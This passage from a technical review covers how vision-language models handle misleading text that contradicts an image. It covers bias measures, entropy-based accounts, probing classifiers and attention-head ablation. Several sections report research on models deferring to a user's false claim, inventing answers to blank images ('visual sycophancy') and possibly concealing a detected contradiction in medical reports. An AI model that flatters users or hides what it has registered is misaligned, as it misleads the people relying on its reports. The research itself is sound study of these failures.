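In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) used nearly the same rule on texts that are closer to primers. They took short photograph captions and changed the one word or phrase that answers the question, for example by naming another animal. They tested four open models on 2,000 items. Each model answered with the two options in both orders, and the researchers used the differences between the orders to estimate the measurement error and correct for it.

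| Model | Text weight ÷ image weight | Average odds of the text's answer against the image's |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 1.32 | 2.7 to 1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 1.23 | 3.7 to 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.94 | 0.58 to 1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.68 | 0.20 to 1 |

In these results, the models that followed the text also gave it more weight. Some models therefore seem to have a real bias toward text, including one that remains after correction for measurement error. The two LLaVA models are older than most of the models Barua and colleagues tested. The three larger models also ran in compressed 4-bit form, which may have changed their answers somewhat.

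Basavaraj and Chandel control for models that favor a particular answer. They pair each item with its reverse, so one photograph might show a dog with a caption about a cat, and the other a cat with a caption about a dog. A model that follows the text answers "cat" and then "dog". A model that answers "dog" both times matches the image once and the text once.

LLaVA-1.6 followed the text in both items of 40.9% of pairs and gave the same answer to both in 40.6%. InternVL3 followed the image in both items of 52.0% of pairs and the text in both items of 15.2%. The researchers attribute the repeated answers to a preference for one concept, but some may reflect indecision, because a model that chose at random between the two options would repeat its answer in half of all pairs. A test in one direction would have counted only about half of the pairs with repeated answers as following the text,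 not all of them as the researchers write, because the repeated answer matches the text in just one of the two items.

For the red bus, the partner item is a blue bus with the primer "The bus is red." If a model answers "red" to both, its answer about the blue bus is weak evidence that it follows text.

### Task difficulty as an explanation

Before these studies, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) had found in *Mixed Signals* that whether models prefer the image or the text depends on how hard the task is. They built five sets of conflicts from graphs, functions, polynomials, science questions and descriptions of photographs. In the polynomial conflicts, the plot and the formula had different roots. Models mostly followed the formula when it was linear and relied more on the plot as the degree rose. On graphs with 32 or more edges, most of the five models relied on the picture alone.

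Their measure of bias is the percentage of answers that match the image minus the percentage that match the text. They calculate it only on items that the model answered correctly when the sources agreed. Across models and tasks, bias ranged from +56.8 to −74.4. The table shows GPT-4o's bias alongside its accuracy with each source alone, in percent.

| Task | Text alone | Image alone | Bias (+ image, − text) |
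|---|---|---|---|
| Are two points in a graph connected? | 92.9 | 96.0 | +52.3 |
| Is a function convex or concave? | 94.1 | 92.5 | −65.2 |
| What are the roots of a polynomial? | 34.7 | 98.8 | +42.3 |
| Physics and chemistry questions | 92.9 | 84.8 | +19.1 |
| Where are the objects in a photograph? | 98.8 | 67.7 | +6.9 |

Strength of evidence can easily explain the polynomial result, since GPT-4o could rarely solve the formula and the plots marked the roots in red. Accuracy doesn't explain the first two rows, where the sources are almost equally good but the preferences are far apart. In the last row, GPT-4o even slightly favored the source it read less well.

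One possible reason is that the model weights the two sources differently in different tasks. Another is that accuracy is too coarse a measure of evidence, since a model can be right 93% of the time from either source alone and still be much surer of one. Barua and colleagues make a similar point about the shift toward images on harder problems. A longer formula may supply weaker evidence while the weights stay fixed, or the weights may change. Only the log-odds from each source alone, measured at each level of difficulty, would show which.

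### Relative uncertainty as an explanation

*When Modalities Conflict* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures confidence item by item. Its images show coloured shapes at 14 levels of difficulty, from a single large shape to a small one among 70 others. The false text has three levels of difficulty. The easiest states that the triangle is blue. A harder one says that the triangle is the same colour as some familiar blue object, so the model has to work out the colour.

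They measure uncertainty as entropy, H, which is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on one answer and grows as the probability spreads out. With H_text from the text-only run and H_image from the image-only run, the relative uncertainty is

ΔH = 2 × (H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image)

ΔH runs from −2, when the model is certain only about the text, to +2, when it is certain only about the image. In all six models, from the LLaVA and Qwen families, the share of answers that followed the text fell steadily as ΔH rose.

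A model's balance point is the value of ΔH at which it follows each source half the time. A negative balance point indicates a preference for the image, because the text must be easier than the image for the model to follow both equally often. On the coloured shapes, Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL did because more of the images were easy for it to read. But Qwen2.5-VL had the more negative balance point, so its preference for images was stronger.

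Like the weighted sum, this account separates ability from preference, but ΔH does not show how uncertain the model is overall. Entropies of 0.01 and 0.03 give the same ΔH as entropies of 0.5 and 1.5, although the model is nearly certain about both sources in the first case and unsure about both in the second. Entropy also measures only how sure a model is, not which answer it favours. Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by analysing only items that the model answers as intended from each source alone.

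The balance point varies considerably between their own datasets, although they call it a stable, inherent preference. It is safer to treat it as specific to a model and a kind of question. Barua and colleagues also fit their weights this way.

### Where a simple weighted sum may fail

Whether a model is more sensitive to changes in the image or the text can depend on the task. Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, degraded one source while keeping the other clean. In their arithmetic items, the image showed one written problem and the text gave another. Five of six open models shifted more when the text became hard to read than when the image did. In conflicts between a chart and a written report, all six shifted more when the chart became hard to read. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern on both tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed it on the charts.

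These results don't necessarily mean that the weights changed, because the same nominal level of damage may destroy more evidence in a chart than in a paragraph. Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy each model lost when given only the damaged source, and the reversal remained. But accuracy is an incomplete measure of evidence, as GPT-4o's results show.

A weighted average can also hide a switch between sources. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports an experiment in which six VLMs estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line. The image showed the marker as a blurry blob, and a sentence gave a slightly different range for its position. All six models gave the image more weight when it was more reliable, though the weight rose less steeply than it would for an ideal observer.

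However, between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the text. An average weight of 0.3 on the image can therefore come from a model that copies the text on most trials and uses the image on the rest. This behaviour is hard to see in colour questions, because no answer lies between "red" and "blue". The weights also changed with the wording of the prompt.

The evidence from larger commercial models is mixed. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) had nine models estimate lengths, positions and distances from text, images or both. Many relied less on the image once it was blurred. GPT-5 Mini estimated distances in a maze almost perfectly from text, but gave the poorer image too much weight when it had both. A flexible non-linear rule fitted Llama 4 Maverick's estimates better than any weighted average.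 The text and the image in this study described the same thing, so the results may not carry over to cases where they contradict each other.

The weighted sum also has no term for order. Barua and colleagues always put the image before the text, but Li and colleagues found that swapping the order of an image and a false description can shift the log-odds by several points. A tester should therefore fit separate weights for each position of the primer.

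### From passages to primers

The main results come from small, open models, partly because the method needs access to probabilities. Its scores are also only a proxy for what a model would write. Barua and colleagues average the log-probability over the tokens of each answer so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. As a result, the "log-odds" are not exact, and the 60% in the example does not predict how often a user would read "blue".

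They checked the scores by letting each model reason and then choose between the two answers. Among the choices that stayed the same when the option letters were swapped, 75–82% matched the sign of the score. Where the scores were most decisive, 82–94% matched. Ghosh and colleagues found 75.4% agreement with a similar score. Guessing would give about 50%, so the scores are informative about averages but unreliable for a single close item.

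Small details of format can also distort these measurements. Gemma 3 answered with a capitalized "No" while assigning almost no probability to the lowercase "no" that the researchers were scoring. In a check of 90 items, starting the model's reply with "The answer is" raised the median combined probability of the two candidate answers from about 3 in 100 million to 6 in 10.

The method is also difficult to apply to "The bus is blue." because replacing one of its four words at random either removes "blue" or leaves the claim almost intact. Weaker wordings, such as "The bus may be blue" or "The bus is a cool colour", would give a more gradual scale. The tester also needs several levels of blur, because a single item gives only one combined measurement, which isn't enough to determine two unknown weights.

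A user's claim may work differently again. Islam and colleagues found that a false statement was less effective when worded with "I am convinced" than when stated outright. Testing both wordings without the photograph would help explain why. If the hedged version still changes the model's answers less, the model treats it as weaker evidence. If the two versions have equal effects without the photograph and differ only when it is present, the wording has changed how much weight the model gives the text.

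## Testing whether a primed model still registers the image

If a primer changes a model's answer from "red" to "blue", the change doesn't show whether the model still extracted the colour from the photograph. It may have failed to do so, or it may have extracted "red" and answered with the text anyway. A better visual encoder might help in the first case, but in the second the model already has the information it needs.

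Putting the photograph before the primer can rule out part of the first explanation. A causal mask then keeps the visual tokens' vectors identical in the primed and unprimed runs. If the model reliably answers "red" without the primer, those vectors must also contain enough information for that answer in the primed run. The later text positions may still fail to pick up the colour, or pick it up so weakly that a short primer outweighs it.

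### Four kinds of test

In the first test, the tester runs the model on many photographs of red and blue buses, saves the activations (the vectors the model computes) from one layer, and trains a simple classifier to tell the colours apart from them. The classifier is then tested on new photographs in primed runs. If it still identifies the colour when the model answers wrongly, that layer contained the colour. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random red bus as redder than a random blue one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Each primer must appear equally often with red and blue buses, because if every red bus came with "The bus is blue.", the classifier could identify the colour from the primer.

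The second test switches off attention heads, the units in each layer that pass information between positions. The tester replaces a head's output at every position with its average over all T positions:

new output at each position = (1/T) × Σ original outputs

The head then passes on no token-specific information. If the answer changes from "blue" back to "red", the head helped the primer work.

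In the third test, the tester copies activations from one run into another. For example, they save the activations from a run with a neutral primer, insert them at the same layer and positions in a run with a contradicting primer, and let the model finish. If the answer returns to "red", the replaced activations influenced it. The two primers should have the same number of tokens so that the positions line up.

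The last test compares what the model writes about the photograph with and without the primer. It is often the only one of the four available for commercial models, because the others require access to activations. However, the model's written reasoning may omit or misrepresent what determined its answer.

### Why decodable information may go unused

A constructed example shows how a classifier can succeed while the model ignores the same information. Suppose the vector at the last position contains just two numbers. The first, a, is +1 for a red bus and −1 for a blue one. The second, b, is +1 if the primer says "red" and −1 if it says "blue". The model computes its answer from

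s_red − s_blue = 0.2a + 2b

For a red bus with the primer "The bus is blue.", this gives 0.2 − 2 = −1.8, so the model answers "blue". A classifier given only *a* identifies the bus's colour every time. If the 0.2 were 0, the classifier would still be right every time, but the colour would have no effect on the model's answer.

A classifier trained on raw pixels, without the model, could also identify the colour. A high AUC therefore shows only that the information is available. A tester has to change the activations to find out whether the model uses it. This method is also limited, because the altered activations may be unlike any that a real prompt produces, and other heads may compensate for a disabled one.

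### Counting objects that aren't there

In January 2026, *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* applied the second test to a counting task. The researchers asked three models how many objects were in each image and kept the images that each model counted correctly. They then asked for descriptions of those images with prompts that presupposed one to five more objects than were there, such as "Describe the four waterlilies in the image" when there were three.

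With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. They followed the prompt in roughly 20–40% of cases, mainly when it was wrong by only one. Above four objects, they followed it in close to 80–90% of cases, and the size of the error hardly mattered. They followed even much larger exaggerations, and Qwen2-VL-7B described 52 wine glasses arranged in 13 rows and four columns.

The researchers link this change to falling confidence. As the number of objects grows, the models give less probability to the true count and more to its neighbours, even when they answer correctly. But confidence explains only part of the change, since the correlation between these probabilities and following the misleading prompt was 0.46 for Janus-Pro-7B, 0.37 for Qwen2-VL and only 0.10 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Lucky guesses may explain some of the rest. Without a misleading prompt, the models counted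 seven objects correctly only 48–56% of the time, so one correct count is weak evidence that a model can count that many. With six objects, however, they were right 86–89% of the time, about as often as with three.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers disabled each one separately and ranked them by how often the answer changed from the prompted number to the true one. They then disabled the top three together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten together in each of the other models. The table gives the percentage of responses to the misleading prompts.

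| Model | Prompted number, intact | Prompted number, random heads off | Prompted number, selected heads off | True number, intact | True number, selected heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6 | 37.8 | 1.4 | 45.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5 | 54.6 | 3.2 | 37.7 | 70.7 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1 | 58.3 | 10.2 | 30.5 | 70.9 |

Disabling random heads from the same layers had little effect, so the result depends on which heads are disabled. Only part of the reduction in copying became correct counting. In Qwen2-VL, responses with the prompted number fell by 53 points and those with the true number rose by 33. The remaining 20 points went to responses with another number or no number.

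The models could therefore still get the right count from the image while the misleading prompt was present. This favours the second explanation but doesn't prove it, because disabling the heads could restore the right answer in either of two cases. The intact model may have counted three waterlilies and then given the prompt's number instead, or copying that number may have kept it from counting at all. Testing whether a classifier can detect the true count in the intact model during a misleading prompt would help distinguish these cases.

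Disabling the same heads also made the models less likely to repeat a wrong colour from the prompt, in a test much like "Describe the blue bus." LLaVA-OneVision's rate fell from 99.0% to 4.8%, Qwen2-VL's from 79.7% to 20.3% and Janus-Pro's from 85.2% to 44.6%. With the heads disabled, the three models named the right colour in 79.2%, 70.1% and 45.1% of cases respectively, and many of the other responses named no colour. The researchers chose these heads using only the counting task, so the result is good evidence that the heads do more than copy numbers.

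Side effects were small on the tests the researchers ran. Accuracy on the direct counting question rose by 4.4 points for LLaVA-OneVision and changed by less than one point for the others. On MM-Vet, a test of general skills with images, the largest drop was 1.7 points, for Janus-Pro. When the task was to repeat a true sentence about the image, Qwen2-VL's score fell from 100% to 96%. Disabling too many heads did much more damage. Qwen2-VL corrected 67.1% of the answers that had followed the prompt with the top three heads off, but only 3.4% with the top ten off.

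These tests don't show whether the models still benefit from correct primers. When the prompt gave the true number as a digit, disabling the heads made Qwen2-VL 32.6% less likely to write that number as a word and 13.6% more likely to write it as a digit. Disabling the heads therefore also changes how the model uses correct text, not only how it responds to false claims.

The most influential head in each model is in its first layer. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision have different visual encoders but the same underlying language model, and they share their top two heads and half of their top ten. This suggests that the copying comes largely from the language model. It is less clear what each head does. Janus-Pro's top head attends mostly to the image, which is unexpected for a head that copies text. The study covers only three models of about 7 billion parameters, so larger models may behave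 differently.

A successful intervention may still leave the answer wrong. In an example from *CRAFT* (2026), a medical model was asked whether a finding came from a disease process or a physical injury, and misleading text favoured injury. Before the intervention, the right answer scored 4.04 lower than "injury", which made "injury" about 57 times as probable. Changing selected heads reduced the gap to 0.89, or about 2.4 times. The model still answered "injury", so a flip rate would have shown no effect.

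### Whether models represent the conflict

*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) addresses more directly what a model represents. The study paired pictures with false captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked four models to report either the picture or the caption.

They trained classifiers to identify what the picture showed, what the caption said, and whether the two agreed. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the first two classifiers became very accurate after the early layers. The third peaked later, at close to 100% in the final layers. The models therefore seem to extract the content of the picture and caption first, and information about their disagreement afterwards. Hua and colleagues note that this doesn't mean a model uses that information appropriately.

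The relative prominence of the two sources, picture and caption, in a model's activations predicted its answers. Hua and colleagues grouped the activations without using labels, then checked whether the groups matched the pictures or the captions better. Across models, datasets and requests, the requested source's advantage in this comparison correlated with accuracy at 0.94. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures, Qwen2.5-VL's activations grouped by caption even when the question was about the picture, and the model reported the picture correctly only 31.4% of the time. On Pascal VOC, the grouping changed to match the request, and accuracy was 91.7%.

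Hua and colleagues then multiplied the output of individual heads in Qwen2.5-VL by ten. They describe router heads, which favour whichever source the question asks for, and promotion heads, which always favour the same source. The table shows accuracy in percent. CUB-Color contains pictures of birds with one main colour.

| Amplified head | Report picture, Pascal VOC | Report picture, CIFAR-10 | Report caption, Pascal VOC | Report caption, CUB-Color |
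|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 34.5 | 86.0 | 78.1 |
| Router | 95.2 | 44.5 | 92.3 | 73.2 |
| Image promotion | 96.3 | 47.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| Caption promotion | 73.5 | 24.8 | 96.3 | 95.6 |

The caption questions show that the image promotion head pushes the model toward the image even when it should answer from the caption. A test that asked only about pictures would miss this and suggest that the head improves the model. The router head helps with both kinds of question on Pascal VOC but not on CUB-Color. Even the best of these interventions left accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures below 50%.

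Unlike these questions, "What colour is the bus?" doesn't specify whether to use the photograph or the sentence, so a model may represent the conflict between them well and still be unable to determine which colour the user wants.

### Asking about the image piece by piece

A tester without access to activations can ask separate questions about the visual facts needed for the answer. Fang, Chen and colleagues did this in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (September 2026), using fill-in-the-blank sentences. In one photograph, women are playing soccer on a beach and men are playing volleyball. The model has to complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach." There is no primer, but the language prior favours "volleyball".

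Fang and colleagues break the task into four stages. They first ask whether anyone is playing soccer, then whether the women are playing soccer and the men volleyball. In the third stage, they ask about the false combinations, with the women playing volleyball and the men soccer. In the fourth, they use the original sentence.

Researchers compared items on which models corrected a wrong text-only answer after seeing the image with items on which they kept the wrong answer. For four models, average scores on the first three stages were 9.8, 10.7 and 33.7 points lower when the wrong answer remained. On those items, Gemma 3 4B confirmed the true combinations 87.5% of the time but rejected the false ones only 16.1% of the time.

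The researchers conclude that excluding misleading visual cues is a critical step. However, the correct answer is always "yes" in the first two stages and always "no" in the third, so a model that always said "yes" would score 100%, 100% and 0%. Some of the difference between stages may reflect a tendency to answer "yes". Adding questions to the first stage whose correct answer is "no", such as whether anyone is playing tennis, would show how much.

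According to the published figures, the five models still completed the sentence wrongly on about 4–9% of the items where they had passed all three perception stages. A model can therefore answer the relevant visual questions correctly and still give the wrong final answer, though this was uncommon. All five were less accurate when the language prior was extremely strong, but only by 1.8 to 7.8 points, and each difference could be due to chance.

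A separate question also changes what the model looks for. If a primed model calls a red bus blue but answers "yes" to "Is the bus red?" in a new conversation, it can extract the colour when asked, but it may not have done so in the primed run. PVFH-Bench's direct questions about absent objects have the same limitation.

### Failed perception or deference to text

Two studies seem to disagree about which explanation is right. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, argue that models usually encode the visual fact but fail to act on it. Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026), in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, argue that models which never object to a false medical report were uncertain about the conflict, rather than hiding a contradiction they had detected.

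| | Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, April 2026 | Eldagla and colleagues, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 493 objects in altered colours | Chest X-rays |
| What conflicts with the image | The object's usual colour | A written report that doesn't match |
| Misleading text in the prompt | None | Yes |
| Models | Ten | Four, all among those ten |
| Classifier AUC | 0.99–1.00 halfway through seven models | 0.64–0.65 |

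Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared each model's final scores for the visible colour and the usual one, such as "blue" and "yellow" for a blue banana. The visible colour scored higher on 58–96% of the altered pictures, depending on the model. Their classifiers were almost equally confident whichever colour the model favoured. This suggests that the model did not always miss the unusual colour when it answered wrongly.

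The classifiers may have distinguished altered pictures from ordinary ones by an odd appearance or traces of editing, without identifying the colour. The researchers list classifiers trained on specific colours as a more targeted test for the future, which suggests theirs were not trained that way.

They also inserted activations from the run with the yellow banana into the run with the blue one, which changed 60–84% of answers from the visible colour to the usual one. Replacing activations only at the visual tokens had most or all of this effect, while replacing them only at the text tokens had almost none. This shows that the model uses the visual tokens, but it is weaker evidence of why the language prior sometimes overrides the image, because the inserted activations also come from a picture in which yellow is the right answer. Pushing the activations toward those of altered pictures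 raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.8 points in three models, so most of the errors remained.

Eldagla and colleagues used text much closer to a contradicting primer. They gave the models 972 mismatched pairs, such as a normal X-ray with an abnormal report, and asked whether the image supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. No model answered "contradicts". Qwen2-VL answered "supports" for at least 99% of each type of pair, while LLaVA-1.5-7B gave an invalid response for most pairs.

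If InternVL2-8B had detected the contradictions but did not report them, pushing its activations in the direction associated with mismatched pairs might have made it answer "contradicts". At the strongest setting, "supports" fell from 89.8% to 83.1% and "inconclusive" rose from 8.5% to 16.9%, but "contradicts" stayed at zero. Removing the "inconclusive" option raised "contradicts" to 3.0% for normal X-rays with abnormal reports, compared with 1.3% for correctly matched pairs. It stayed at 0% for the other two types of mismatched pair.

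These results are evidence against the idea that the models confidently registered a contradiction without reporting it, but they don't establish that the models were uncertain. The researchers did not check whether the models could recognise the abnormalities without a report. If the models couldn't, there was little to hide or be uncertain about. The models may also have tended to answer "supports", and the researchers may have used the wrong direction to push the activations. The researchers have not yet tested a classifier on the text alone, so even the weak classifier signal may come partly from the reports.

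The two sets of evidence are compatible. All four X-ray models also appear in the colour study, so the results probably differ more because of the task than because of the models. A banana's colour is easy to extract, so an error may come from how the model weighs it, whereas an abnormality on an X-ray may be too faint for the same model to extract. This fits the evidence from Bayesian weights that both a source's strength and the model's bias toward it matter.

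The decisive test for primers would take images on which the model reliably identifies the relevant fact, add false text, and, when the model follows the text, use a classifier to check whether its internal activations still encode that fact. Neither study runs this test. The counting study roughly meets the first two conditions, but it disables attention heads instead of checking whether the intact model still represents the true count.

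Hong and Quan (2026) examine this question in *To See or To Please* by blanking the image. Across nine open models and 9,000 combinations of model and item, they classify 5.6% as perceptual blindness. In 28.1%, the model registered the blank image and its output depended on it, but the model still invented an answer. They call this visual sycophancy, though there is no false claim for the model to agree with. Pixtral-12B answered in 72% of cases, while the newer Qwen3-VL models refused in 93–98%, so findings about one generation may not apply to the next.

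### How primers change what models write about an image

Islam and colleagues looked for where a primed model's written reasoning first moved toward the wrong answer. AI judges sorted these points into categories such as reading the image, deriving an answer from it and acknowledging the user's claim.

On clocks, the model's reported reading of the image changed first in 86–100% of the affected responses, depending on the model. For example, a model might report the hands in positions that fit the suggested time. On questions about stereotypes in photographs, 64–100% of the affected responses began by deferring to the user. Pathology images produced both patterns. When the same claims came as challenges after a model's first answer, all five models expressed doubt more often, and all except Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed their reading of the image less often and deferred more. This may be because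 the models' first reading was already part of the conversation.

These categories are only a rough guide, because people who labelled a sample showed only fair to moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The clock results also come from very few images, since each model had read only 1 to 17 clocks correctly without a primer.

Only 0.1–0.5% of responses to primers contained reasoning that resisted the primer but then gave the primer's answer, as a model would if it wrote that the bus looks red and then answered "blue". This doesn't settle whether the models registered the image. A model may misread a clock because of the primer, or it may accept the suggested time and write a description to match.

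To test whether the reasoning affects the answer, Islam and colleagues took items on which a model had followed the primer in all five wordings. They replaced the primed reasoning with the model's own reasoning from the unprimed run, kept the image and the primer, and let the model write only a final answer. Across three models, 79.2% of the answers to mathematics problems with figures became correct again. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.2 recovered almost every answer, and GPT-5.4 Mini recovered about half. On pathology images, only 31.4% of the answers became correct again.

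Islam and colleagues conclude that the reasoning drives the answer on multi-step problems. But the restored reasoning already leads to the right answer, so the model may complete it without using the image again. The lower rate for pathology may partly reflect lucky guesses in the unprimed run, since the reasoning behind a guess would do little to counteract the primer. Repeating the test without the image would show whether the image still contributes. If about 79% of the mathematics answers still recovered, the written reasoning would be enough to explain the recovery.
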